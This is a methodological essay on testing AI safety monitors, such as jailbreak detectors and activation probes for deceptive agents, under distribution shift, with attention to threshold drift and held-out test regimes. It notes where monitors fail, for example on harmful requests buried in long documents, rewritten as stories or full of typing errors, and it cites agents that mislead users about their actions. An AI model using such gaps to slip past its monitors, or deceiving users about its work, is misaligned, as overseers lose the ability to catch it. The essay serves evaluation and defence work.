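Long texts cause both failures from the worked example. A probe that averages over the whole text dilutes a brief harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, so its scores on long attacks fall below the threshold and it misses nearly all of them. A probe that takes the highest reading raises too many false alarms, because a longer text has more chances of a high reading. If each passage had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold and the passages were independent, a harmless document of 100 passages would be flagged 63% of the time. The probe that adds up 20 such maxima flagged 82% of long harmless documents.

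Resetting the threshold on the long documents would have made some of these probes look much better. The error rates do not show how much better, because a probe can also lose the ability to rank long attacks above long harmless documents, which a new threshold would not fix.

The best probes handled long documents about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost far less to run. Rewritten attacks were harder to detect. Kramár and colleagues selected one probe for further experiments, which takes the highest weighted average over ten tokens. It missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks but 42.46% of attacks rewritten as stories.

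### What the Gemini team's choices were scored on

The team trained each probe from 100 random starting points (seeds) and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This follows the rule but did not help much. Compared with the median seed, the chosen seed reduced test error by 0.8 percentage points on average across ten types of probe, and for one type it was slightly worse. Choosing the seed by test error would have reduced test error by 2.1 points. The team could not have achieved most of that gain with only the short validation data.

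The scoring of the automated search is less clear. The team used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on those that score best, to try about 2,500 probe designs. According to the main text, the score was a weighting of validation errors that excluded jailbreaks and false alarms on long documents. According to the appendix, it included false alarms on long documents with a weight of 40 and missed attacks in long documents with a weight of 4. The search also used some long documents otherwise kept for evaluation, according to the appendix.

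The two accounts disagree about whether the search's score included long harmless documents, but neither rules out that it included long attacks. AlphaEvolve began with the attention-weighted average, and its final design cut missed long attacks from 87.88% to 4.76%. This is good evidence that a search can find a probe for long documents, but it doesn't estimate how the probe would handle a shift absent from the search. The new design missed 11.28% of known jailbreaks, which neither account includes in the score, while the starting probe missed 2.40%. The new design did better on attacks rewritten as stories, so the search did not simply improve performance on long documents at the expense of other inputs. The two probes' thresholds also gave slightly different false alarm rates, which accounts for some of the difference in their results.

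Kramár and colleagues argue that the search probably did not contaminate their results much, because the design it found also worked well on a different model and different data. Those data were classification tasks, such as ethics and news topics, whose training and test examples came from the same distribution. Good results on those tasks cannot show whether the design suits these particular long documents.

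The team also made some choices after seeing test results. It proposed probes based on maxima to fix a weakness it had found on long inputs, and it chose a probe for further experiments by comparing test errors, passing over one that scored slightly better but varied more between seeds.

The same question arises for a combined system, in which the probe decides clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. The system accepts requests that score below one threshold and flags those above a second. In one passage of the paper, the team says it set both thresholds on validation data. In another, it says the results came from sweeping over thresholds and plotting the test data, which it considers harmless because it varied only one parameter. With so few options, luck probably contributed little to the results. But the best range of scores to pass to the language model depends on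 how far a shift moves the scores, which developers would not know for a new regime.

The team also changed its error measure once. It first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which produced few false alarms but very high miss rates, so it raised the weight to 5. The paper reports both versions. The AlphaEvolve design missed 30.30% of long attacks and 47.28% of known jailbreaks under the original weights, compared with 4.76% and 11.28% under the new ones. Changing how errors are weighted can therefore matter as much as changing the probe, and developers should settle the weights before they look at the shifted results.

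### Strict limits on false alarms

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be weak in practice, even when no threshold has drifted, because a monitor that reads heavy traffic must keep its FPR very low. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested this with AI agents that carry out everyday tasks such as returning a purchase and sometimes give the user a misleading report of what they did. They replayed the agents' transcripts through another language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations to recognise such reports. A separate language model supplied the labels.

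The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts from Gemini agents. It caught all 37 deceptive transcripts at an FPR of 5%, 56.8% of them at 2%, and only 18.9% at 1%. With so few positive cases, these rates are imprecise (95% intervals of about 41% to 71% at 2%, and 9% to 34% at 1%), but the drop is too large to be due to chance alone.

The thresholds were set using neutral turns, which are single steps where the agent did nothing deceptive. It is unclear from the main text whether those turns came from the test transcripts or from separate data. If they came from the test transcripts, the figures were measured at thresholds that nobody could have set in advance.

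Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms per turn but detections per transcript, and transcripts in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, an FPR of 2% per turn would put at least one false alarm in 28% of honest transcripts, and 1% would do so in 15%. High scores probably cluster in the same transcripts, which would lower both figures, but an operator who reviews whole transcripts still needs the false alarm rate per transcript.

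Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set thresholds on separate calibration data. The probes monitored an agent that had just read a planted instruction, and predicted whether it would obey. Each task consisted of ten attempts, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole task. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts, but at the threshold meant to give false alarms on 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed at least once. This limit was strict because, if attempts were independent, 5% per task would allow false alarms on only about 0.5% of attempts.

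Gao set thresholds for a 10% false alarm rate, but the two main monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. There were fewer than the 40 positive tasks Gao had required for firm conclusions, so Gao labels the evidence insufficient.

The drift is clearer in *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), which tested jailbreak detectors on four language models. The paper set each threshold so that 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection scored above it, then measured the FPR on harmless prompts that real users had written. For one detector, MTK, the FPR was 23.6%, 11.6%, 27.2% and 25.2% on the four models. The FPR rose because real users' prompts score higher on MTK than curated ones. Sampling noise from the 200-prompt calibration set would move the FPR by about 1.5 points, too little to explain a rise of 7 to 22 points.

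### Thresholds set on source data alone

Developers can set a threshold without data from the test regime if they decide in advance how to derive it from regimes they already have. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) does this for a monitor that watches a stream of jailbreak prompts and raises an alarm when they start to come from an unfamiliar source. The procedure sets one limit on alarms when all prompts come from a single known source and another on alarms when the stream switches between known sources. It then picks the lowest threshold on a fixed grid that stays within both limits on validation streams. It uses no inputs or labels from the held-out source.

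Including switches between known sources is sensible because it stops the monitor from treating every change as a new source, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will handle new kinds of harmless traffic correctly. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) states that calibration on source data requires harmless cases to have the same score distribution in the source and test populations. Tehabsim and colleagues' results show that this can fail badly.

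In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) use "source-only calibration" to mean choosing which probe to move to a new language model, rather than setting a threshold. They describe each input by its angular distances to a shared set of example inputs, so that a probe trained on one model's activations can work on another's. They choose the available probe that works best on the other source models, without using labels from the new model.

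This is a proper way to select a probe. On a safety task with prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, the chosen probes had an average AUROC of 0.864 on the new model, compared with 0.949 for probes trained on that model. Bakker and Louizos found larger losses in the TPR at an FPR of 10%. However, they calculate that TPR with a threshold that gives an FPR of exactly 10% on the evaluation data, so the result applies only if the threshold has been reset for the new model. A threshold carried over with the probe could do worse, and the reported figures do not show by how much.

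### Recalibration after deployment

Where operators adjust a detector's threshold after installing it, the test should include that adjustment, because a fixed-threshold test would measure a problem they will quickly fix. For example, if a pneumonia detector's threshold will be tuned on 200 local X-rays, the test should include that tuning.

The number of harmless cases needed depends on the FPR the operator wants to guarantee. Suppose the operator collects m independent harmless cases from the new site and uses the highest score among them as the threshold. The true FPR exceeds a limit α only if all m scores fall below the point that a share α of harmless scores exceed. The probability of this is (1 − α)^m. For 95% confidence it must be at most 5%, so

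m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

This gives 29 cases for an FPR of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent harmless cases, so the procedure set no threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.874. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) notes that 150 normal images are too few to guarantee an FPR of 1% at this confidence. By the formula, they are enough to guarantee about 2%.

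These must be independent cases. Three hundred turns from ten conversations, or images from a single production batch, count for far fewer.

With only the minimum of 299 cases, the operator has to use the highest score as the threshold, which is usually stricter than necessary. With more cases, the operator can use a lower-ranked score and keep the same guarantee. The table shows typical results for the normal example after all scores have risen by 1. It compares the fixed threshold with thresholds that guarantee an FPR of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

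| Threshold | Local harmless cases used | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed on familiar data | none | 9.2% | 95% |
| Highest local score | 299 | 0.2% | 57% |
| Fifth-highest local score | 1,000 | 0.5% | 66% |
| 84th-highest local score | 10,000 | 0.8% | 73% |
| Reset on the test data | the whole test set | 1.0% | 75% |

Even after recalibrating the detector on 299 local cases, an operator would catch only 57% of attacks, rather than the 75% in the last row.

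Harmless cases are often easy to get. If only one request in a thousand is an attack, an operator can set the threshold to flag 1% of unlabelled local traffic, and the true FPR will be slightly below 1%. This doesn't work on a site under heavy attack, because harmful requests make up much of the flagged 1% and the flag rate is no longer close to the FPR.

An operator cannot use harmless cases to measure how many attacks the detector still catches. After a shift that raised only the harmless scores, the recalibrated detector in this section's first table had the intended FPR of 1% but a TPR of 37%. An operator needs about 72 labelled attacks from the new regime to measure a TPR of around 75% to within 10 percentage points, and about 288 to measure it to within 5 points. Few customers will have that many. Tehabsim and colleagues found that recalibrating on real users' prompts controlled false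 alarms better but also revealed kinds of jailbreak that the detectors mostly missed despite a high AUROC.

Recalibration also fits the threshold to the overall mixture of inputs a site receives. Suppose a tenth of harmless requests are long documents whose scores are higher by 1, and the operator adjusts a single threshold until the overall FPR is 1%. The threshold rises to about 2.59. Users with long documents then have an FPR of 5.6%, while the TPR on short requests drops from 75% to 66%. Separate thresholds for long and short requests would solve this, because software can measure length. They would not help with disguised requests, because the detector would first have to identify which requests were disguised, and if it could do that, it would have little need for a separate threshold.

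Developers can report both situations by testing the detector twice on each test regime. They first apply the threshold they locked before opening the test data and record the FPR and TPR. They then set aside a stated number of local cases, recalibrate on them by a rule written down in advance, and measure both rates on the remaining cases. Tehabsim and colleagues similarly compare thresholds from 200 curated prompts with thresholds from about 1,000 real ones, measuring false alarms on 500 others. They also recommend reporting the TPR separately for each kind of attack, since an average can hide a kind that the detector almost never catches.

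The fixed-threshold result describes how the detector performs before a customer has local data. OD-test, the procedure for outlier detectors described earlier, reports only this kind of result. The recalibrated result shows what resetting the threshold on local data can fix. If the gap between the two results is large, the customer should collect harmless cases before relying on the alarms, but if TPR is low in both, a new threshold will not be enough.

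## Isolating held-out regimes in practice

A threshold fixed in advance protects the final measurement only if the rest of the detector is fixed too. The engineers who build the detector of harmful requests can achieve this in seven steps:

1. Write down the claim. For example, the detector will catch at least 70% of requests for help with cyber-attacks, in forms the engineers neither trained nor tuned it on, and will flag at most 1% of harmless requests.
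2. List the regimes that may turn up in use, and assign each to training, validation or test according to its kind.
3. Fix the labels, the metrics and the rule for setting the threshold. The rule might be to take the lowest threshold that keeps the FPR at or below 1% in every validation regime.
4. Develop the detector on the training and validation regimes, then freeze the code, the version of the language model, the text cleaning and the threshold. If the engineers publish a hash (a short code computed from the files), others can check later that nobody changed them.
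5. Record every query to the test data from the day they arrive. Reading a few examples counts as a query, and the log should state who made it and what they learned.
6. Test once on each test regime.
7. Report the result for every test regime, with the number of harmful and harmless cases.

The engineers might assign their regimes like this:

| Role | Regimes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Short English prompts | Fitting the probe |
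| Validation | Other languages, typing errors | Choosing the layer, settings and threshold |
| Test | Long documents, disguised requests | The final measurement |
| Reserve | Requests spread over several messages | A later test, if the first goes badly |

Typing errors are easy to generate and make a demanding validation regime. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested a probe that reads a language model's activations only at the end of the user's message. About three ordinary typing errors per message cut the probe's true positive rate from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false positive rate.

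Some inputs belong to two regimes. A Portuguese request presented as fiction is both foreign-language and disguised, so the engineers should keep it out of the validation data. Some disguised requests use deliberate misspellings, and the engineers should report results on those separately because they tuned on typing errors.

### Assigning regimes by kind

Datasets with different names can contain nearly the same kind of input. Fomin compared withholding one dataset at a time with withholding a whole category of attack. On two datasets of plainly harmful requests, the probe's accuracy was 71.1% when the other dataset stayed in training and 44.6% when both were withheld. Withholding both removed only 920 of about 105,000 prompts, but those included the closest examples of that kind of request. For jailbreaks and instructions planted in outside material, accuracy fell by one percentage point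 or less, presumably because the datasets in those categories were less alike.

Withholding a whole dataset can still leave exact copies of its prompts in training, because some prompts also appear in other datasets. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless, but incorrectly states that withholding whole datasets eliminates this leakage. The engineers should remove the duplicates before they assign any regimes.

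Each regime also needs both harmful and harmless cases. If every long document in the test contained an attack, a detector could succeed by flagging long inputs, and its FPR and AUROC on those documents would be undefined.

Labels need the same protection as thresholds. Engineers who recheck only the cases where the detector disagrees with the label will raise its score with every correction and miss the wrong labels that match its output. If they find label mistakes after the test, someone who cannot see the detector's output should recheck a random sample or the whole set.

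Engineers can reasonably rerun the test if it crashes halfway through, provided that they log both runs and change nothing that could affect the score, but a disappointing score is not a good reason to rerun it.

### After a bad result

Suppose the frozen detector catches 72% of disguised requests but only 20% of attacks in long documents. The engineers should record both figures as the result for that version. They can then read every missed attack, form an explanation and test it. For example, in *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues found that probes for detecting malicious inputs performed poorly on unfamiliar data. This led them to suspect that the probes had learned superficial patterns, and controlled experiments confirmed it.

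Long documents are now development data. The engineers have also seen the score for disguised requests, so they can use that regime to check that a new version is no worse, but not as the final test. When the new version is ready, they freeze it and test it on the reserve regime.

A team with no test data in reserve can report the new score on fresh long documents as an adaptation result and wait for new kinds of request to test on. Attacks invented after the freeze make a particularly good test because nobody could have tuned on them.

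The engineers must report the failed version along with the successful one. A detector that works in only 30% of regimes has a 66% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. Readers who see only the pass will think the detector is far more reliable than it is.

### Nested leave-one-regime-out evaluation

A team with few regimes may be reluctant to reserve any of them. It can instead test on every regime in turn, as long as it repeats all its choices each time. With eight regimes, the procedure is as follows:

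1. Set one regime aside.
2. Use the other seven to make every choice, including the layer, the features, the text cleaning, the probe's settings and the threshold. To compare settings, leave out each of the seven in turn, train on six and score on the seventh.
3. Retrain on all seven regimes with the best settings, and score the result once on the regime set aside in step 1.
4. Start again with a different regime set aside, forgetting all earlier choices, until each of the eight has had its turn.
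5. Report all eight scores.

The winning settings may differ between rounds, so the eight scores describe the whole procedure rather than any single detector. To build the product, the team repeats step 2 on all eight regimes and trains on all of them.

Many teams skip the inner comparison and choose the settings with the best average over the held-out regimes, then report that same average. With the spreads from the example of twenty probes, this would overstate performance in a new regime by about 1.2 points with eight held-out regimes and 6.4 points with one. More regimes reduce the bias, but it still favours the team's own method if rival methods had fewer settings to choose from.

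Fomin's study is partly nested in this sense. Each probe was tested on a dataset it hadn't been trained on, but for three of the four main language models, Fomin chose the layer and token position by accuracy on the held-out datasets. For the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, Fomin kept the final layer even though another scored half a point higher. Accuracy on that model ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the seven combinations tried, so the choice can matter.

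Nesting takes more computation. With twenty settings and eight regimes, the team has to train 568 probes. This count assumes that a probe trained without regimes 1 and 2 is reused when either one is set aside, which roughly halves the work. With 29 regimes, the team has to train 8,149 probes, which takes about 17 days on one machine at three minutes each. This is feasible for simple probes but rarely for large models that need retraining each time.

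Nested evaluation works for choices that a program makes by a fixed rule, because the program can be rerun in each round without its earlier choices. But an engineer who reads the errors on long documents in one round will remember them in the next, so a team that also designs features by hand still needs a regime nobody has looked at.

### Holding out 29 datasets

David and colleagues followed Fomin's protocol with a larger collection of datasets. They trained five types of probe on Llama 3.1 to recognise malicious prompts, leaving out each of 29 datasets in turn. They used the final layer by default, following Fomin's paper, and fixed the other settings once for all rounds.

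Only seven of the 29 datasets contained both malicious and harmless prompts, so the AUROCs below come from those seven. The accuracy column covers all 29, with the threshold fixed at 0.5.

| Probe | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation between datasets | AUROC with all scores pooled | Accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token of the message | 0.814 | 0.164 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
| Linear, mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.127 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
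| Small neural network, averaged over all tokens | 0.844 | 0.131 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.918 | 0.057 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| Highest readings | 0.879 | 0.084 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

The paper compares the best held-out mean, 0.918, with 0.998 for ordinary cross-validation. But the 0.998 belongs to the linear probe on the last token, whose mean on held-out datasets was 0.814. It also comes from all 29 datasets mixed together, where a probe can score higher by detecting which dataset a prompt came from, while the held-out figures average the AUROC within each of seven datasets. A fairer comparison would use ordinary cross-validation scores within the same seven.

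Even so, the results varied too much between datasets for the fall to be an artefact. The standard deviation of the linear probe's AUROC between folds was 0.0001 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.164 when each fold was a whole dataset.

The fixed threshold failed badly on some datasets. On APIGen-MT, a set of harmless conversations in which a model uses software tools, all five probes flagged at least 97% of the conversations. Much of the remaining tool-use data consisted of attacks, so the probes may have learned to treat the format itself as a sign of an attack. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of tools, the linear probe on the last token caught 100% of the attacks, but the probe based on the highest readings, which had the best overall accuracy, caught only 6.6%.

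David and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5 because it needs no data from the held-out dataset. That is a fair test of a probe deployed without local calibration, but 0.5 does not correspond to any particular FPR. They also reset the threshold on each of the seven mixed datasets to give an FPR of 1%. The linear probe's average TPR was then 38.9%, against 97.4% under ordinary cross-validation, so most of the loss in performance comes from how the probe ranks prompts rather than from the threshold.

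The 29 datasets are not all independent regimes. For instance, the paper lists the same online repository as the source of two sets of harmless programming exercises, and all five probes scored at least 99% on both.

### Regimes are the sample size

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes to detect deception in the same Llama model and tested them on two unfamiliar datasets, AI Liar (54 examples) and Roleplaying (742 examples). The best AUROC was 0.992 on AI Liar and 0.706 on Roleplaying.

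These two figures come from different probes, and nobody could have known in advance which probe to use on which dataset. But the probe that did best on Roleplaying also scored above 0.95 on AI Liar, so the choice of probe explains little of the gap. Tuning on AI Liar does not explain it either, because Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer using only the training data.

They suggest that AI Liar is closer to the training data. In both datasets, the honest and deceptive examples contain the same answer and differ only in the instructions or background given to the model, whereas in Roleplaying the answers differ. They add that model size may also matter, since earlier work reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70-billion-parameter model.

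With 742 examples, the sampling error on the Roleplaying score is only about 0.04 in either direction. That margin applies only to Roleplaying and not to a third kind of deception, which might resemble either dataset. If the two datasets were a random sample of regimes, a 95% confidence interval for the probe's average score over all regimes would cover the whole scale from 0 to 1.

A formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a team tests a detector on R regimes with n examples each. Let τ be the standard deviation of its true accuracy between regimes, and σ the standard deviation of the result on a single example. The standard error of its average accuracy, as an estimate for all such regimes, is

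√(τ²/R + σ²/(Rn))

Adding examples without adding regimes reduces only the sampling error within regimes. If accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points between regimes, 10,000 examples from one regime estimate that average with a standard error of 10 points. Using 100 examples from each of ten regimes reduces the standard error to 3.4 points with a tenth of the data.

Passing every test is also weak evidence when there are few tests. The calculation used earlier for harmless cases applies to regimes too. If the request detector meets its targets in both test regimes, the engineers can be 95% confident only that it would meet them in at least 22% of regimes. With the same confidence, passing in ten out of ten would raise that share to 74%, and they would need 59 out of 59 to raise it to 95%. These figures assume that the regimes are independent random draws, but developers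 usually test on the data they can get.

Testing each model on several regimes also reduces the gain from choosing settings on the test data. Yu and colleagues measured that gain on photographs sorted by background. It was 0.49 points when they chose hyperparameters for a single test domain, 0.23 when they chose one set for two domains and 0.10 when they chose one set for three. For three styles of picture in another dataset, the gain fell only from 0.82 to 0.53.

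### Guarding the test data

A team that holds its own test data has to resist looking at them for months, often under pressure to show progress. Several safeguards can help:

| Safeguard | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Someone outside the team holds the data and runs the frozen system | Repeated submissions can still reveal what works |
| Licence terms | The terms forbid tuning on the data | Nobody can easily detect a breach |
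| Query limit | The team gets a fixed number of scores | Each score still informs the next version |
| Preregistration | The team publishes its claim, regimes and metrics before testing | The team may have tuned on the data earlier |
| Reusable holdout | A program limits what each score reveals about individual examples | The team can still tune to the regime |

A private test set is the strongest of these if its holder reports a score only once. But to test a probe, the holder needs the language model's activations, so the company has to share its model or let the holder work on its premises. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez et al., 2024) also lists closed evaluation data among the practices that stop others from reproducing a result. The holder can reduce this problem by publishing each test set after replacing it.

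Barbu, Mayo and colleagues released ObjectNet in 2019 as a test set with no accompanying training set. It contains 50,000 photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings. Its licence forbids using the images to tune the parameters of any model. This makes the intended use clear, but a team could argue that picking the better of two finished models does not tune any parameters, so a licence should also mention model selection.

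Query limits, such as DomainBed's single query per configuration, work better if the holder of the test data also returns less information. A team learns much less from a pass or fail than from a score to two decimal places or a list of errors.

Leech and colleagues point out that researchers can preregister an evaluation more easily than the design of a model, which tends to change as they work. They also recommend canary strings, unique codes placed in test files so that developers can filter the files out of their training data, though these work only if developers do the filtering. A forum post, *published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, suggests that newer models may have picked up bad behaviour from a published insider-trading scenario, although its creators had included a canary. If so, exposure to test data can lower a score as well as raise it.

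### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) designed a way to answer many queries from the same test data in *The reusable holdout*. Developers have a working sample, which they can examine freely, and a program keeps a second sample hidden. The program handles each query as follows:

1. It calculates the score the developers ask for on both samples.
2. It compares the two scores. If they differ by less than a set tolerance, which it varies slightly at random, it returns the score on the working sample.
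3. If they differ by more, it returns the score on the hidden sample with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the tolerance is 3 points. If a probe scores 82% on the working sample and 81% on the hidden one, the program answers 82%, and the developers learn almost nothing new about the hidden sample. A probe that scores 86% on the working sample and 80% on the hidden one has probably overfitted to the working sample. The program might then answer 80.4%, which is the hidden score plus noise that hides the influence of any single example.

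Dwork and colleagues proved that developers can ask a very large number of questions this way, as long as few of them expose overfitting. In a simulation where the labels had no relation to the data, repeated use of an ordinary holdout made a classifier look much better than chance. The reusable holdout correctly estimated the classifier's accuracy at about 50%.

The proof assumes that both samples come from the same distribution. If the working sample contained short prompts and the hidden sample contained long documents, nearly every probe would score differently on the two, and the budget would soon run out. If the engineers instead put half of the long documents in each sample, they could still tune to long documents. A probe that reads only the middle of each document, where the test's designers always put the harmful request, might score 95% on both halves. The program would return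 95%, which is accurate for those documents but badly wrong for real attacks.

The reusable holdout can limit only the inflation that comes from sampling noise, which was a small part of the total in the example of twenty probes. It is therefore useful for an in-distribution test, or for a validation regime that a team will consult many times, but it cannot keep a test regime unfamiliar.

### What isolation costs

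Data held out for testing cannot improve the model. In the Gemini study, an attention-weighted probe missed most attacks in long documents unless it was trained on such documents. A company would have no good reason to ship the weaker probe just to keep long documents as a held-out test.

A company can test the frozen detector, then add the test regimes to the training data and release the retrained version. It should state that the reported test results are for the earlier version. It should also check that the new version does no worse on the validation regimes, since retraining can change the detector's output scores and make the old threshold wrong.

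Reserving a regime also makes model selection less reliable. In the example of twenty probes, choosing by one validation regime instead of two would lower the chosen probe's score in a new regime by about 0.7 points. Accepting that loss to gain another test regime seems reasonable when a team has only one, but not when it already has ten.

The protocol also slows diagnosis. Engineers might fix the detector in a day if they could read the attacks it missed in long documents, but they learn of the problem only after the freeze. Validation regimes that expose a wide range of faults shorten the delay. If whoever holds the test data discovers a failure that could harm users of a product already on sale, they should tell the engineers at once and no longer count that regime as held out.

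### Questions for a paper that claims robustness

Leech and colleagues describe 44 questionable practices that can inflate reported results in machine learning. They do not estimate how common these are, and many can happen by accident. Combined with the problems specific to unfamiliar data, their list suggests these questions:

- Which regimes is the claim about?
- How many test regimes are there, and do they differ in kind from the data used for training and validation?
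- Did the researchers change anything after their first look at the test results? Leech and colleagues call further tuning after a test "over-hyping".
- Did any settings or design choices come from earlier papers that used the same test data?
- Which data determined the threshold?
- Did a single model produce all the scores, or did the researchers report the best model for each test set?
- How many versions, random seeds and metrics did they try? Leech and colleagues cite a spurious gain of 1.82% on ImageNet from keeping the best of 10,000 seeds.
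- Did the competing methods get as much tuning and the same access to test data?
- Does the paper report every regime the researchers tested, including the failures?
- Could the pretraining data have included the test regime?

Few papers answer all of these questions, but *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) comes closer than most. Mahato and Ren trained a probe to recognise when OpenVLA, a model that controls robots, is about to fail at a task. The probe had an AUROC of 0.972 when part of the camera image was covered, as in the training data, and 0.689 when the image was shifted about instead. Changing the colours caused no failures in 100 attempts, so they report that they could not score the probe on this change.

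In one table, Mahato and Ren compare what they did with what a proper held-out test would need. They disclose there that training and evaluation used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. They therefore claim only that the probe can, in retrospect, separate the steps before a failure, not that it can predict failures in new attempts.
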